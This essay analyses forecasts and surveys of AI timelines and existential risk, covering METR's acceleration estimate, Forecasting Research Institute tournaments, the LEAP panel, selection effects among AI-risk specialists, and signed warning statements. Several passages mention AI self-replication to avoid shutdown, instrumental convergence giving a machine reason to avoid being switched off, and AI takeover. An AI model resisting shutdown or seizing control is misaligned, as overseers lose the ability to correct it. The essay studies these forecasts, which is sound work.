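Then in November METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI itself. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, call this the biggest single reason for a much larger revision. Kokotajlo, previously the most bullish of them, had given even odds that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. Roughly, this means AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI. All of them now think such AI will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

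The group's record is a reason to take it seriously. Todd judges that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the pace in its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, which makes that one of the more accurate forecasts of the period. But METR's number surprised even this group, whose most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November 2026. A result that surprising is a reason to doubt the measurement as well as the model. Suppose METR would report such a speed-up 80% of the time if it were real, and 10% of the time if it were not. Someone who fully trusted the 4% should then think it only 25% likely to be real. Lifland and colleagues think it much more likely than that, which makes sense if they no longer trust the model. They offer several hypotheses about why the model was wrong but reached no strong conclusion.

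They also check the new date against a handful of simpler methods, most of which point to 2027 and one to mid-2028. The methods share inputs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Several start from METR's estimate or were chosen to match it, and another extends a graph Anthropic published showing how much of the company's research AI can do. If Anthropic is unusual, or its progress is hard to measure, most of the methods will be wrong together.

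The forecasting group Sentinel also moved its forecast for superhuman AI earlier, from 2031 to about 2028, as Nextgov/FCW reported in November in *"I was seriously wrong"*. How much this adds depends on why Sentinel changed its forecast. Suppose an observer gives superhuman AI before 2029 a 25% chance, and each group's revision has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the two groups relied on separate evidence, the observer should move to 75%. If Sentinel was also reacting to METR's report and did nothing to check it, the two revisions count as one and the observer should move only to 50%. Because the revisions came close together and both followed the same prominent report, an observer should stay near 50% unless Sentinel turns out to have had independent reasons.

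## Forecasting tournaments with AI experts and superforecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, brought experts and superforecasters together for four months and offered them money both for forecasting well and for persuading each other. By contrast, most people who answer a survey about AI risk spend a few minutes on it, and hardly any have to defend their answers to someone who disagrees.

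### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants. Williams, who wrote up some of the results with the institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Only about 30 of the experts specialized in AI, while others specialized in risks such as nuclear war and pandemics. Participants went through four stages, in which they worked in teams, revised their forecasts and wrote out their reasons. The organizers gave prizes for good reasons.

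Rewarding accuracy was harder, because forecasts about 2100 can't be checked until then. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had proposed in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasters be scored on how well they predict one another's judgments. The tournament used this method, called reciprocal scoring, for dates after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who predicted best got the highest scores. This gives participants a reason to take opposing arguments seriously, but it also rewards them for predicting a mistake that everyone shares.

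Hadshar, who reported the AI results with the institute, gives these medians:

| What AI causes | By | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (more than 10% of people die within five years) | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| | 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| | 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| | 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| | 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

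The AI experts thought extinction by 2100 about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. Anyone who quotes only one number from the tournament therefore favours one group's forecast, perhaps without knowing it. For example, IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the tournament put the risk of extinction from AI "near 3 per cent", which is only the experts' figure.

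The two groups agreed more about how to allocate resources. Hadshar reports that when participants divided an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the various risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters did so even though they thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100. They may have thought AI risk was underfunded. When they divided $50 billion in a hypothetical world with no existing spending, they ended up giving slightly more to nuclear risk than to AI.

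### Why four months of argument changed so little

Neither group persuaded the other much. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) point out that this would be puzzling if participants were weighing evidence by the rules of probability. If AI experts were more worried because they knew facts that superforecasters didn't, sharing those facts should have narrowed the gap. They find the result less puzzling if participants were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, which is easier when no result can prove them wrong for decades. As evidence, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

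Some participants had simpler explanations. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one said they had waited more than a week for feedback on forecasts and had forgotten the details by then. Teammates were "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". Another doubted that anyone changes their mind about something so complicated in a comment thread. In addition, 51% of experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters.

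In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and more conversation, including video calls. According to its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, it picked 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended the concerned participants. Over eight weeks the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

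The skeptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, though many participants said the arguments weren't why they had changed their numbers. Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the remaining gap, since each side could summarize the other's case well. But the organizers had chosen people who strongly disagreed, so the result is weak evidence about whether people with milder opinions would change their estimates.

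Different expectations about the next few years didn't explain the gap either. The participants looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down, but the institute calculated that learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap on average. Near-term economic effects and progress on most AI capabilities were weaker cruxes.

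Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100, with the skeptics giving a median probability of 90% and the concerned group 88%. They disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. The skeptics thought that killing everyone would remain difficult even for an advanced AI, and they expected society to respond better to the danger than the concerned group did. The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery.

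Experts disagree about AI's economic effects in a similar way. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a 2026 survey, finds that most of their disagreement comes from differing views on what highly capable AI would do to the economy rather than how soon it will arrive.

The institute thinks the two sides also had different starting points. Skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted long theoretical arguments. Concerned participants started from the observation that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as large mammals did on most continents after humans arrived. A commenter on the study replied that people who predict a break with the past have to rely on theory, because there are no past examples to use. Another answered that this doesn't make such arguments more reliable, and that long arguments about the future are usually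 wrong.

The second commenter has a point, but it depends on which outcome requires many things to happen. If extinction requires five independent things to go wrong, each with a 50% chance, its probability is about 3%. If survival instead requires five such things to go right, the probability of extinction is about 97%. The concerned group began its summary of its own position with the claim that survival requires many things to go right. Each side could therefore accuse the other of believing in an unlikely chain of events, and a general distrust of long arguments can't settle which side is correct.

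### How the forecasts for 2025 turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
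| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Suppose an observer in 2022 thought the two groups equally likely to have the better picture of AI progress. The Olympiad result alone favors the experts by a likelihood ratio of 8.6 to 2.3, or about 3.7 to 1. All four results depended on language models improving faster than expected, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Multiplying their ratios, which gives about 65 to 1, would be correct only if they were independent. A ratio of about 3 or 4 seems fair to me, which would raise the observer's confidence in the experts from 50% to 75% or 80%.

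The experts did worse than the superforecasters on green technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the total was 0.01 million. So the experts may just expect more change in their own fields than superforecasters do, which would have made their forecasts better on AI and worse on climate technology.

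Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a formula that assumed nothing would change, or one that extended the existing trend. Many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or numbers that move slowly, which such formulas predict well. The median of all the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it still didn't beat the trend formula.

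The institute had hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose estimates of long-range risk to trust. But accuracy on the resolved questions had close to zero correlation with estimates of each risk by 2100, so accurate forecasters weren't noticeably more or less worried than inaccurate ones. The test might have missed a modest relationship because so many of the 38 questions were easy.

This finding weakens an argument for the lower estimates. Hadshar reports that the participants with the best reciprocal scores, meaning those who best predicted other people's forecasts, were less worried than the rest. The median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, a group of only five people. These estimates deserve extra weight if people who are better at predicting others' forecasts are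 also better at predicting the world. But where the institute could check predictions about the world, the more accurate participants did not tend to give lower estimates. Superforecasters also got their higher reciprocal scores by predicting other superforecasters, and they are a small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts with one another.

### Which group an observer should follow

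Superforecasters earned the title on questions that resolved within about two years, mostly about politics and economics. That record shows they can handle probabilities and aren't easily swayed by a good story, but they have forecast AI less accurately than the experts. Also, the forecasts of 88 superforecasters are not 88 separate judgments if they all start from the same observation that the world rarely changes quickly.

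A commenter on the tournament's announcement noted that Samotsvety, a forecasting team with a strong record, and the forecasting website Metaculus both give higher estimates of the risks of AI than the median superforecaster. Hadshar lists a Metaculus estimate of 1.9% for extinction from AI by 2100, five times the superforecasters' median.

The AI experts know more about the subject, but the tournament's sample of them was small and probably more worried than the field as a whole. The organizers advertised on the Effective Altruism Forum (*Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*), and about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. *AI Risk Surveys* (AI Impacts, 2023) adds that the organizers invited Zach Stein-Perlman, an AI Impacts researcher, as an AI expert, although he wasn't one. Two analysts checked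 applicants' publications and work history before classifying them, so a mistaken invitation didn't automatically make someone an expert in the results, but these checks couldn't correct for who chose to apply.

An observer could adjust the superforecasters' risk estimates for their mistake about the speed of AI. After the tournament, the superforecasters gave a median 1% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 on the assumption that AGI would exist by 2070, up from 0.225% for the same people without the assumption. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. By this reasoning, a superforecaster who became certain that AGI was coming would still be far less worried than the experts. Most of the disagreement is about what AGI would do, and neither group has a track record of predicting that.

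I think an observer should lean toward the experts on how fast AI will improve and average the two groups' estimates of how dangerous it will be. With equal weights, the risk of extinction by 2100 is about 1.7%. That figure depends mostly on the experts' higher estimate, and would still be 1.5% if superforecasters had said one in a million. The superforecasters' low estimate therefore isn't enough to justify a figure much below 1%. That would require a reason to give the experts very little weight, such as strong evidence that their estimate resulted from selecting people who were already concerned.

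### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

One way to test that suspicion is to ask a broader group of experts. Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) about once a month, and it plans to continue through 2028. Tetlock and Karger want to record what different groups believe about AI and why. When the panel launched, its experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 AI policy specialists. Many hold senior academic posts, and 20 work at one of five leading AI companies. The institute puts the same questions to 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public, most of whom had been especially engaged participants in earlier research.

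This is a better sample of experts than the tournament's, though it still selects for people willing to answer detailed questions every month. The four professions gave much the same forecasts in the first three surveys. Of 408 comparisons between them, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. The similarity may mean that economists have checked what AI researchers say and found it sound, or that they are repeating it.

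In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters about AGI, defined as an affordable AI system that outperforms a strong human professional at 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every desk job. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) summarizes the experts' answer as a median forecast of AGI by 2050. But that year assumes AGI will arrive before 2100, to which the experts gave a median probability of 80%. A median year implies a 50% chance of arrival by then, and multiplying this by 80% gives only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. This calculation is rough because it combines medians from two questions. Superforecasters also gave a median probability of 80%, with a slightly earlier median year of 2047.

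In 2022 the superforecasters put the probability of AGI by 2070 at only 13%, although under a stricter definition. Events seem to have changed their views more than four months of argument did. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, their average forecast of AI's importance by 2040 rose from 7.50 to 7.89 on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8, while the experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06. They now expect some milestones sooner than the experts do. The median superforecaster expects AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, compared with 2030 for the median expert and 2037 for the median member of the public.

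The next survey, in May and June 2026, covered catastrophic risk. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the experts' median probability of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 as 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly. The tournament's AI experts gave 12% before ChatGPT came out, without assuming rapid progress. The difference suggests that the tournament attracted unusually worried experts. A broader sample therefore narrows the gap between experts and superforecasters, but the risk is still a concern, since even LEAP's figure for slow progress is about the same as the superforecasters' overall estimate in 2022.

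For smaller disasters, the order of the groups reverses. Superforecasters gave a 70% chance that AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public. Optimism about AI doesn't explain the public's lower forecast, since 42% of the public expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters. Perhaps the public expects AI to have smaller effects, both good and bad, since it also forecast less progress than experts on most of the panel's early questions.

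The experts also expect rapid AI progress to bring large benefits. In the survey of June and July 2026, their median forecast for American life expectancy in 2100 was 95 years with rapid progress and 85 with slow progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

### The dispute over the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios

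The panel's first survey described three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the rapid one, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outperforms any human software engineer and independently develops cures for cancer. In the slow one, AI is a useful assistant but doesn't transform society. The institute reported in 2025 that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one a 28% chance.

Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed that the survey had instead asked panelists to imagine that LEAP would vote at the end of 2030 on which scenario best matched reality, and to predict what percentage would choose each one. A predicted share of votes isn't a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

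The share of a future panel that an expert predicts will call AI progress rapid equals the probability that the rapid scenario wins the vote only if the panel is sure to be unanimous. Suppose an expert is certain that AI in 2030 will be somewhere in the middle, and that 23% of the panel will still call it rapid. This expert answers 23% but gives the rapid scenario no chance of winning. Another expert, who sees a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone will call it rapid and otherwise expects nobody to, also answers 23%, and in this case that is the probability that the rapid scenario wins.

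The critics also complained that the summary dropped the words "best matches". If AI stalled completely after 2025, the slow scenario would still be the best match of the three, though it might be far too optimistic about progress. One critic thought the slow scenario was already close to AGI, because its AI could do much of the work of a research assistant or a software engineer.

A defender, who had recommended a large grant to the institute, agreed that the summary was slightly inaccurate but didn't think this mattered much. He read the slow scenario as AI doing some of the tasks in those jobs, not replacing the workers. He also argued that panelists would have given it more than 28% if even that scenario had seemed wildly ambitious. The critic replied that the answers can't show how people would have responded to better options. I agree with the critic, because people offered three scenarios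 may spread their answers across all three whatever the descriptions say. There is some evidence of this in the public's answers. The public expected less progress than experts did on most questions, yet predicted slightly more votes for the rapid scenario, 26% compared with 23%.

The institute accepted the main criticism. In November 2025 it changed the report and its summary to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario as the closest match. One forecaster who answered the question admitted misreading it too, so the original answers may mix predicted votes with probabilities, and rewording the report can't separate them. The later question about AGI avoids this problem because it asks for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists.

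The institute's summaries drew another complaint in February 2026, this time about forecasts of when AI will beat superforecasters. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects that the institute's blog post left out nuance from the full report. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it had a commercial interest in the answer.

The mistake about the scenarios still matters for anyone who uses the 2026 risk figures. The experts gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. To turn these into one overall risk, an observer needs to know how likely each scenario is. The 23% and 28% from 2025 don't provide those probabilities because they are predicted votes.

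## Surveys of people who work on AI risk

People who work on AI risk probably know the arguments about it best, and they are much more worried than AI researchers in general. In February 2026 the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the existential risk field, surveyed its attendees. The 59 who agreed to publish their answers gave a median 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. None of them gave a figure below 5%, which was the median in the AI Impacts survey.

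### The summit survey and its critics

The attendees disagreed widely about the risk. The middle half of their answers ran from 14% to 50%, and nine people gave 70% or more. They also interpreted the question, which didn't mention AI, in different ways. One respondent was thinking mainly of disasters such as a nuclear war after civilization collapses. Another put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought might not be a bad outcome. The 25% is therefore not an estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone.

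The respondents agreed more about timing. Their median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, and half named a year between 2031 and 2036. The survey defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs of 2025 better and more cheaply than people. Respondents who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences over timing account for about 6% of the variation in those estimates.

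Critics of the results objected mostly to the choice of attendees. One complained that the organizers had invited people partly because they shared an outlook, told them to read memos by central figures with that outlook, polled them, and then reported that leaders in AI safety agreed. This critic guessed that the attendees represented about 30% of the thinking in the field. Another critic listed five groups with distinct views, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, campaigners for a pause, and academic machine-learning researchers. An attendee thought that about half of the five were decently represented.

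Campaigners for a pause are probably at least as worried as the typical attendee, and many academics are less worried, so a broader guest list might have spread the answers out without moving the median much. Selection probably affected the dates more consistently because, as a third critic noted, people who think AGI is very far away have less reason to make a career of AI safety.

One of the organizers replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos, that attendees' votes soon determined which memos were most prominent, and that many guests had already thought about these questions. This is a good defense of the risk estimates, since a memo is unlikely to change the mind of someone who has worked on the subject for years. It is less convincing for the answers about priorities. Several widely read memos urged more work on the risk of people using AI to seize power,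 for example to set up a permanent dictatorship, and 43 of the 59 respondents said this risk deserved more resources.

Respondents averaged −0.14, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), when asked whether the field should put more resources into preventing takeovers by AI systems themselves. Selection for concern doesn't easily explain this result, since people who fear such a takeover might be expected to want more. But a critic pointed out that the question was ambiguous, because some respondents may have imagined dividing a fixed budget and others a growing one.

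### A model of selection by conviction

Even a representative survey of people who work on AI risk would reflect a selection effect, because people usually join a field after deciding that its subject matters. Suppose 1,000 people read the arguments for AI risk and 100 find them convincing. Half of those 100 go to work on the problem. Nine of the other 900 also join the field, perhaps because they like the technical puzzles. About 85% of the field's 59 specialists then find the arguments convincing, compared with 10% of all the people who read them.

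If the arguments had convinced 400 readers, the field would have 200 convinced specialists and six unconvinced ones, or 97% convinced. Quadrupling the share of readers who were persuaded raises agreement among specialists by only 12 points. The general rule is:

odds that a specialist is convinced = odds that a reader is convinced × (entry rate of the convinced ÷ entry rate of the rest)

In the example, the convinced are 50 times as likely to enter. The table also shows what happens if they are only five times as likely.

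| Readers convinced | Specialists convinced (50 times as likely to enter) | Specialists convinced (5 times as likely to enter) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 34% | 5% |
| 10% | 85% | 36% |
| 40% | 97% | 77% |
| 80% | 99.5% | 95% |

Suppose an observer wants to know whether the arguments convince 40% of readers or only 10%. One convinced reader, picked at random, favors the higher figure by a likelihood ratio of 4 to 1. One convinced specialist, also picked at random, favors it by only about 1.15 to 1, because most specialists would be convinced in either case. An unconvinced specialist is much stronger evidence, favoring the lower figure by about 5 to 1.

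A large poll could easily distinguish 85% agreement from 97%, but the pollster would also need to know how likely convinced and unconvinced readers were to enter the field. If the arguments had convinced only 100 readers, and the other 900 had been a sixth as likely to enter as in the example, 97% of specialists would still be convinced. Nobody has measured these rates for AI risk. Near-unanimity among specialists is therefore weak evidence of how persuasive the arguments are to everyone who examines them.

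None of this implies that the specialists are wrong. The 100 convinced readers may have been the careful ones.

### Whether knowing the arguments goes with concern

A defender of the specialists can argue that other AI researchers are less worried because they don't know the arguments. Severin Field's 2025 survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, offers some support. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference. The 111 who responded rated how well they knew several terms from machine learning and AI safety.

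One of the terms was instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals whatever their main goals are. A machine that wants to cure cancer and one that wants to win at chess would both have a reason to avoid being switched off, since neither can succeed if it isn't running. Much of the case for AI risk depends on this idea. Only 21% of respondents knew the term well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. (The paper's abstract gives 21% as the share who "had heard of" the term, but the detailed results show that more of them had.)

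People who knew the term better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated (correlation −0.23). The gap was larger for scalable oversight, or methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those familiar with it, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it.

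The correlation between knowledge and concern is too weak to support much. It accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion, and a handful of people could have produced a good part of it. About 9% of respondents were AI safety researchers, most of whom came from a fellowship program that also funded the survey. They knew the vocabulary, and on a five-point scale of agreement that the risks are overstated, they averaged 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. Field could recalculate the correlation without them to see whether knowledge goes with concern among ordinary machine-learning researchers.

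People can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. In the same survey, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. If the same people answered both questions, at least 14% accepted the prediction without being familiar with the term. The most concerned respondents, in turn, knew slightly less about machine learning than the others.

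Even a strong correlation wouldn't show whether studying the arguments makes people worried or worried people are more likely to study them. Field's survey included a small experiment that could have helped settle this, in which respondents were randomly assigned to read one of four short passages. Three were warnings about dangerous technology, and the fourth was a news article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but the passages had no clear effect.

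That is weak evidence against the idea that learning the arguments produces concern. The passages took less than five minutes to read, and only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, about 22 per passage. With groups that small, comparing their final answers would reliably detect only differences of about one point or more on a five-point scale.

### Theism among philosophers of religion

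Philosophers have argued about a similar pattern for years. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports a 2020 survey that 1,785 philosophers completed. Leaving out answers such as "agnostic", 78% of specialists in the philosophy of religion accepted or leaned toward theism, compared with 17% of other philosophers. If the specialists know the arguments about God best, an atheist might seem to have a reason to reconsider.

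By the rule above, selection could explain the gap if theists were about 17 times as likely as atheists to specialize in the subject. That ratio is large but not absurd, because a person who believes in God has an obvious reason to spend a career thinking about God.

De Cruz (2018), in *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, analyzed answers from 139 philosophers of religion about why they entered the field. About 44% mentioned their religious upbringing, identity or experience, and a third mentioned philosophical interest. She also asked whether their beliefs had changed. Eleven of the 85 theists had once been atheists or agnostics, and 12 of the 33 atheists and agnostics had once been believers.

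Undoing those changes gives 86 theists and 32 nonbelievers at the start, so the share of theists fell from 73% to 72%. Almost all of the surplus of theists therefore existed before any of the philosophers changed their minds. Adriano Mannino, quoted in Skeptic Ink's *Philosophy 101 (philpapers induced) #8*, reached the same conclusion from an earlier count of De Cruz's data. He added that more of the philosophers had moved toward atheism or agnosticism than toward theism, which he took as evidence that expertise doesn't favor theism.

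Mannino's second argument doesn't work, because the field began with far more believers who could lose their faith. In the final data, 12 of the 86 original theists (14%) stopped believing, while 11 of the 32 original nonbelievers (34%) came to believe, so the rates favor theism. Neither rate is very trustworthy, though, because the numbers are small, many of the changes happened when people were undergraduates, and theists who lost their faith and then left the field weren't surveyed.

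Other comparisons don't rely on memory. In Bourget and Chalmers's 2009 survey, 77% of graduate students specializing in the philosophy of religion were theists, compared with 72% of faculty. If studying the arguments turned people into theists, the share should have been higher among faculty, although the difference is small enough to be chance. Bourget and Chalmers also compared the answers that the same philosophers, from all specialties, gave in 2009 and 2020. The share of theists went from 10.1% to 10.7%. Philosophers seem to rarely change their minds about God in mid-career, or else the changes cancel out.

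Selection is a less convincing explanation for some other specialties. Newcomb's problem is a puzzle about whether to take one box or two from someone who has probably predicted your choice. 23% of decision theorists would take one box, compared with 46% of other philosophers. Most people meet the puzzle by studying decision theory, so few can have chosen the field because of their answer. Training probably did more than selection to produce this gap, but it can pass on a field's prevailing view whether or not that view is true.

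People can also become biased after they join a field. Draper and Nichols (2013), in *Diagnosing Bias in Philosophy of Religion*, point out that a theist could consistently admit that terrible suffering is strong evidence against God and still think other evidence outweighs it. They say philosophers of religion almost never make such admissions. People who weighed each argument on its merits would sometimes find good ones for the other side.

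An observer can apply this test to people who work on AI risk by checking whether those who expect a catastrophe ever concede that a result is reassuring. Some at least disagree about the evidence. In memos for the 2026 summit, some attendees argued that researchers had substantially reduced the worrying behavior in certain models, while others argued that current models are still misaligned in ways that would be dangerous in a more capable system.

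### What would separate selection from learning for AI

Some researchers have begun to record people's views before and after they hear the arguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) polled the audience at a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. Of about 180 attendees, 89 answered both times. The question assumed that companies would develop AI largely unimpeded. In about an hour, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range.

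The effect depended on what people already knew. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. The experts had presumably heard the arguments before, so this pattern is what one would expect if people update on an argument only once. Two people are too few to suggest that expertise makes anyone less worried.

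The audience had chosen to spend an evening on the topic, so the results are weak evidence about people who would have stayed home. Kestin and Soares also had no comparison group. The moderator raised counterarguments, but Soares was the only guest speaker, and some people may have given higher answers because they felt expected to. If a second audience had heard an equally able skeptic and lowered its estimates by as much as this one raised them, the natural conclusion would be that newcomers tend to agree with the speaker they have just heard.

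Some evidence also comes from people who studied the arguments without having chosen the field. The skeptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project barely changed their risk estimates after eight weeks of debate, which counts against the idea that anyone who learns the arguments becomes worried. But the organizers had picked committed skeptics, who may be unusually hard to persuade.

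Programs that train people to work on AI risk could cheaply collect better data by asking every applicant for a risk estimate, promising not to show it to the people who select applicants, and asking again two years later. If successful applicants started with a median of 20% and ended at 25%, while AI researchers in general stayed at 5%, then 15 points of the final 20-point gap between specialists and other researchers would have existed before the training. Applicants who narrowly missed a place would make a good comparison group, since they resemble those who narrowly got one.

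Researchers would have to follow the people who leave as well. Suppose a field has 100 specialists, 80 of whom are convinced. Over five years, 20 of the convinced change their minds and quit, and five of the unconvinced become convinced. Of the remaining 80 specialists, 65, or 81%, are now convinced. A survey of current specialists would show slightly more agreement than before, even though four times as many people had lost their conviction as had gained it.

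The most direct test would be to randomly assign paid machine-learning researchers to study either the arguments on both sides or something unrelated. If opinions vary as much as they did in Field's survey, a team would need about 250 people in each group to detect a difference of 0.3 points on a five-point scale. That is feasible, though paying them all for several days would be expensive. The team should ask everyone again some months later, when any wish to please the organizers would have faded.

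Such an experiment would measure how persuasive the arguments are, and bad arguments can be persuasive too. The team could allow for this by giving other groups equally polished arguments about unfamiliar but settled questions, some for true conclusions and some for false ones. If researchers accepted 60% of the arguments for true conclusions and 20% of those for false ones, their acceptance of the case for AI risk would have a likelihood ratio of about 3. If they accepted both kinds equally often, an observer would learn nothing about AI risk from their acceptance of the case for it.

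## Signed statements and warnings from AI company staff

Most of the surveys collected anonymous answers. AI scientists and company staff have also issued warnings under their own names, first in signed statements and then, in September 2026, in a burst of posts after a researcher resigned from Anthropic. They put their reputations at risk by speaking publicly, which is a reason to take their warnings more seriously than anonymous survey answers. But it is hard to tell how many other people share their views.

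### Three statements

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence warning about extinction. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* followed in October 2025, and *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July 2026.

| Statement | Published by | Signatories | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence on extinction (2023) | Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit | AI scientists, heads of AI companies, academics from other fields | Make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority |
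| *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) | Future of Life Institute | Scientists, political and religious figures, celebrities, members of the public | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it |
| *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) | Employees of the companies that build the most advanced AI | 1,171 of those employees at publication | US support for an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development |

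The 2023 signatories agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 0.5% could honestly sign that, and so could someone who puts it at 50%. The Center for AI Safety went further in its headline, which said top AI scientists had warned of a "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". The signatories hadn't compared the sizes of the two risks, and people can want governments to work on both without thinking them equally large.

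The 2025 signatories want a ban on superintelligence (AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all mental tasks) until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". They don't specify which scientists count or how many must agree. If 80% of machine-learning researchers thought superintelligence safe and 80% of specialists in AI risk did not, the two groups would disagree about whether there was a consensus.

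Under such a rule, the ban would stay in place as long as experts disagreed, as surveys keep finding they do. Companies can currently build what they like despite that disagreement. The rule would also make agreement less trustworthy, because AI companies would have a strong reason to fund scientists who favored lifting the ban. A consensus reached that way would not meet Miller's condition of social diversity.

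Many of the 2025 signatories have no technical expertise. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and the political strategist Steve Bannon alongside Hinton. Signatures from non-experts are no evidence about whether engineers can control superintelligence. They are slightly more relevant to the signatories' other condition for lifting the ban, "strong public buy-in", because they suggest that opposition extends beyond people who work on AI.

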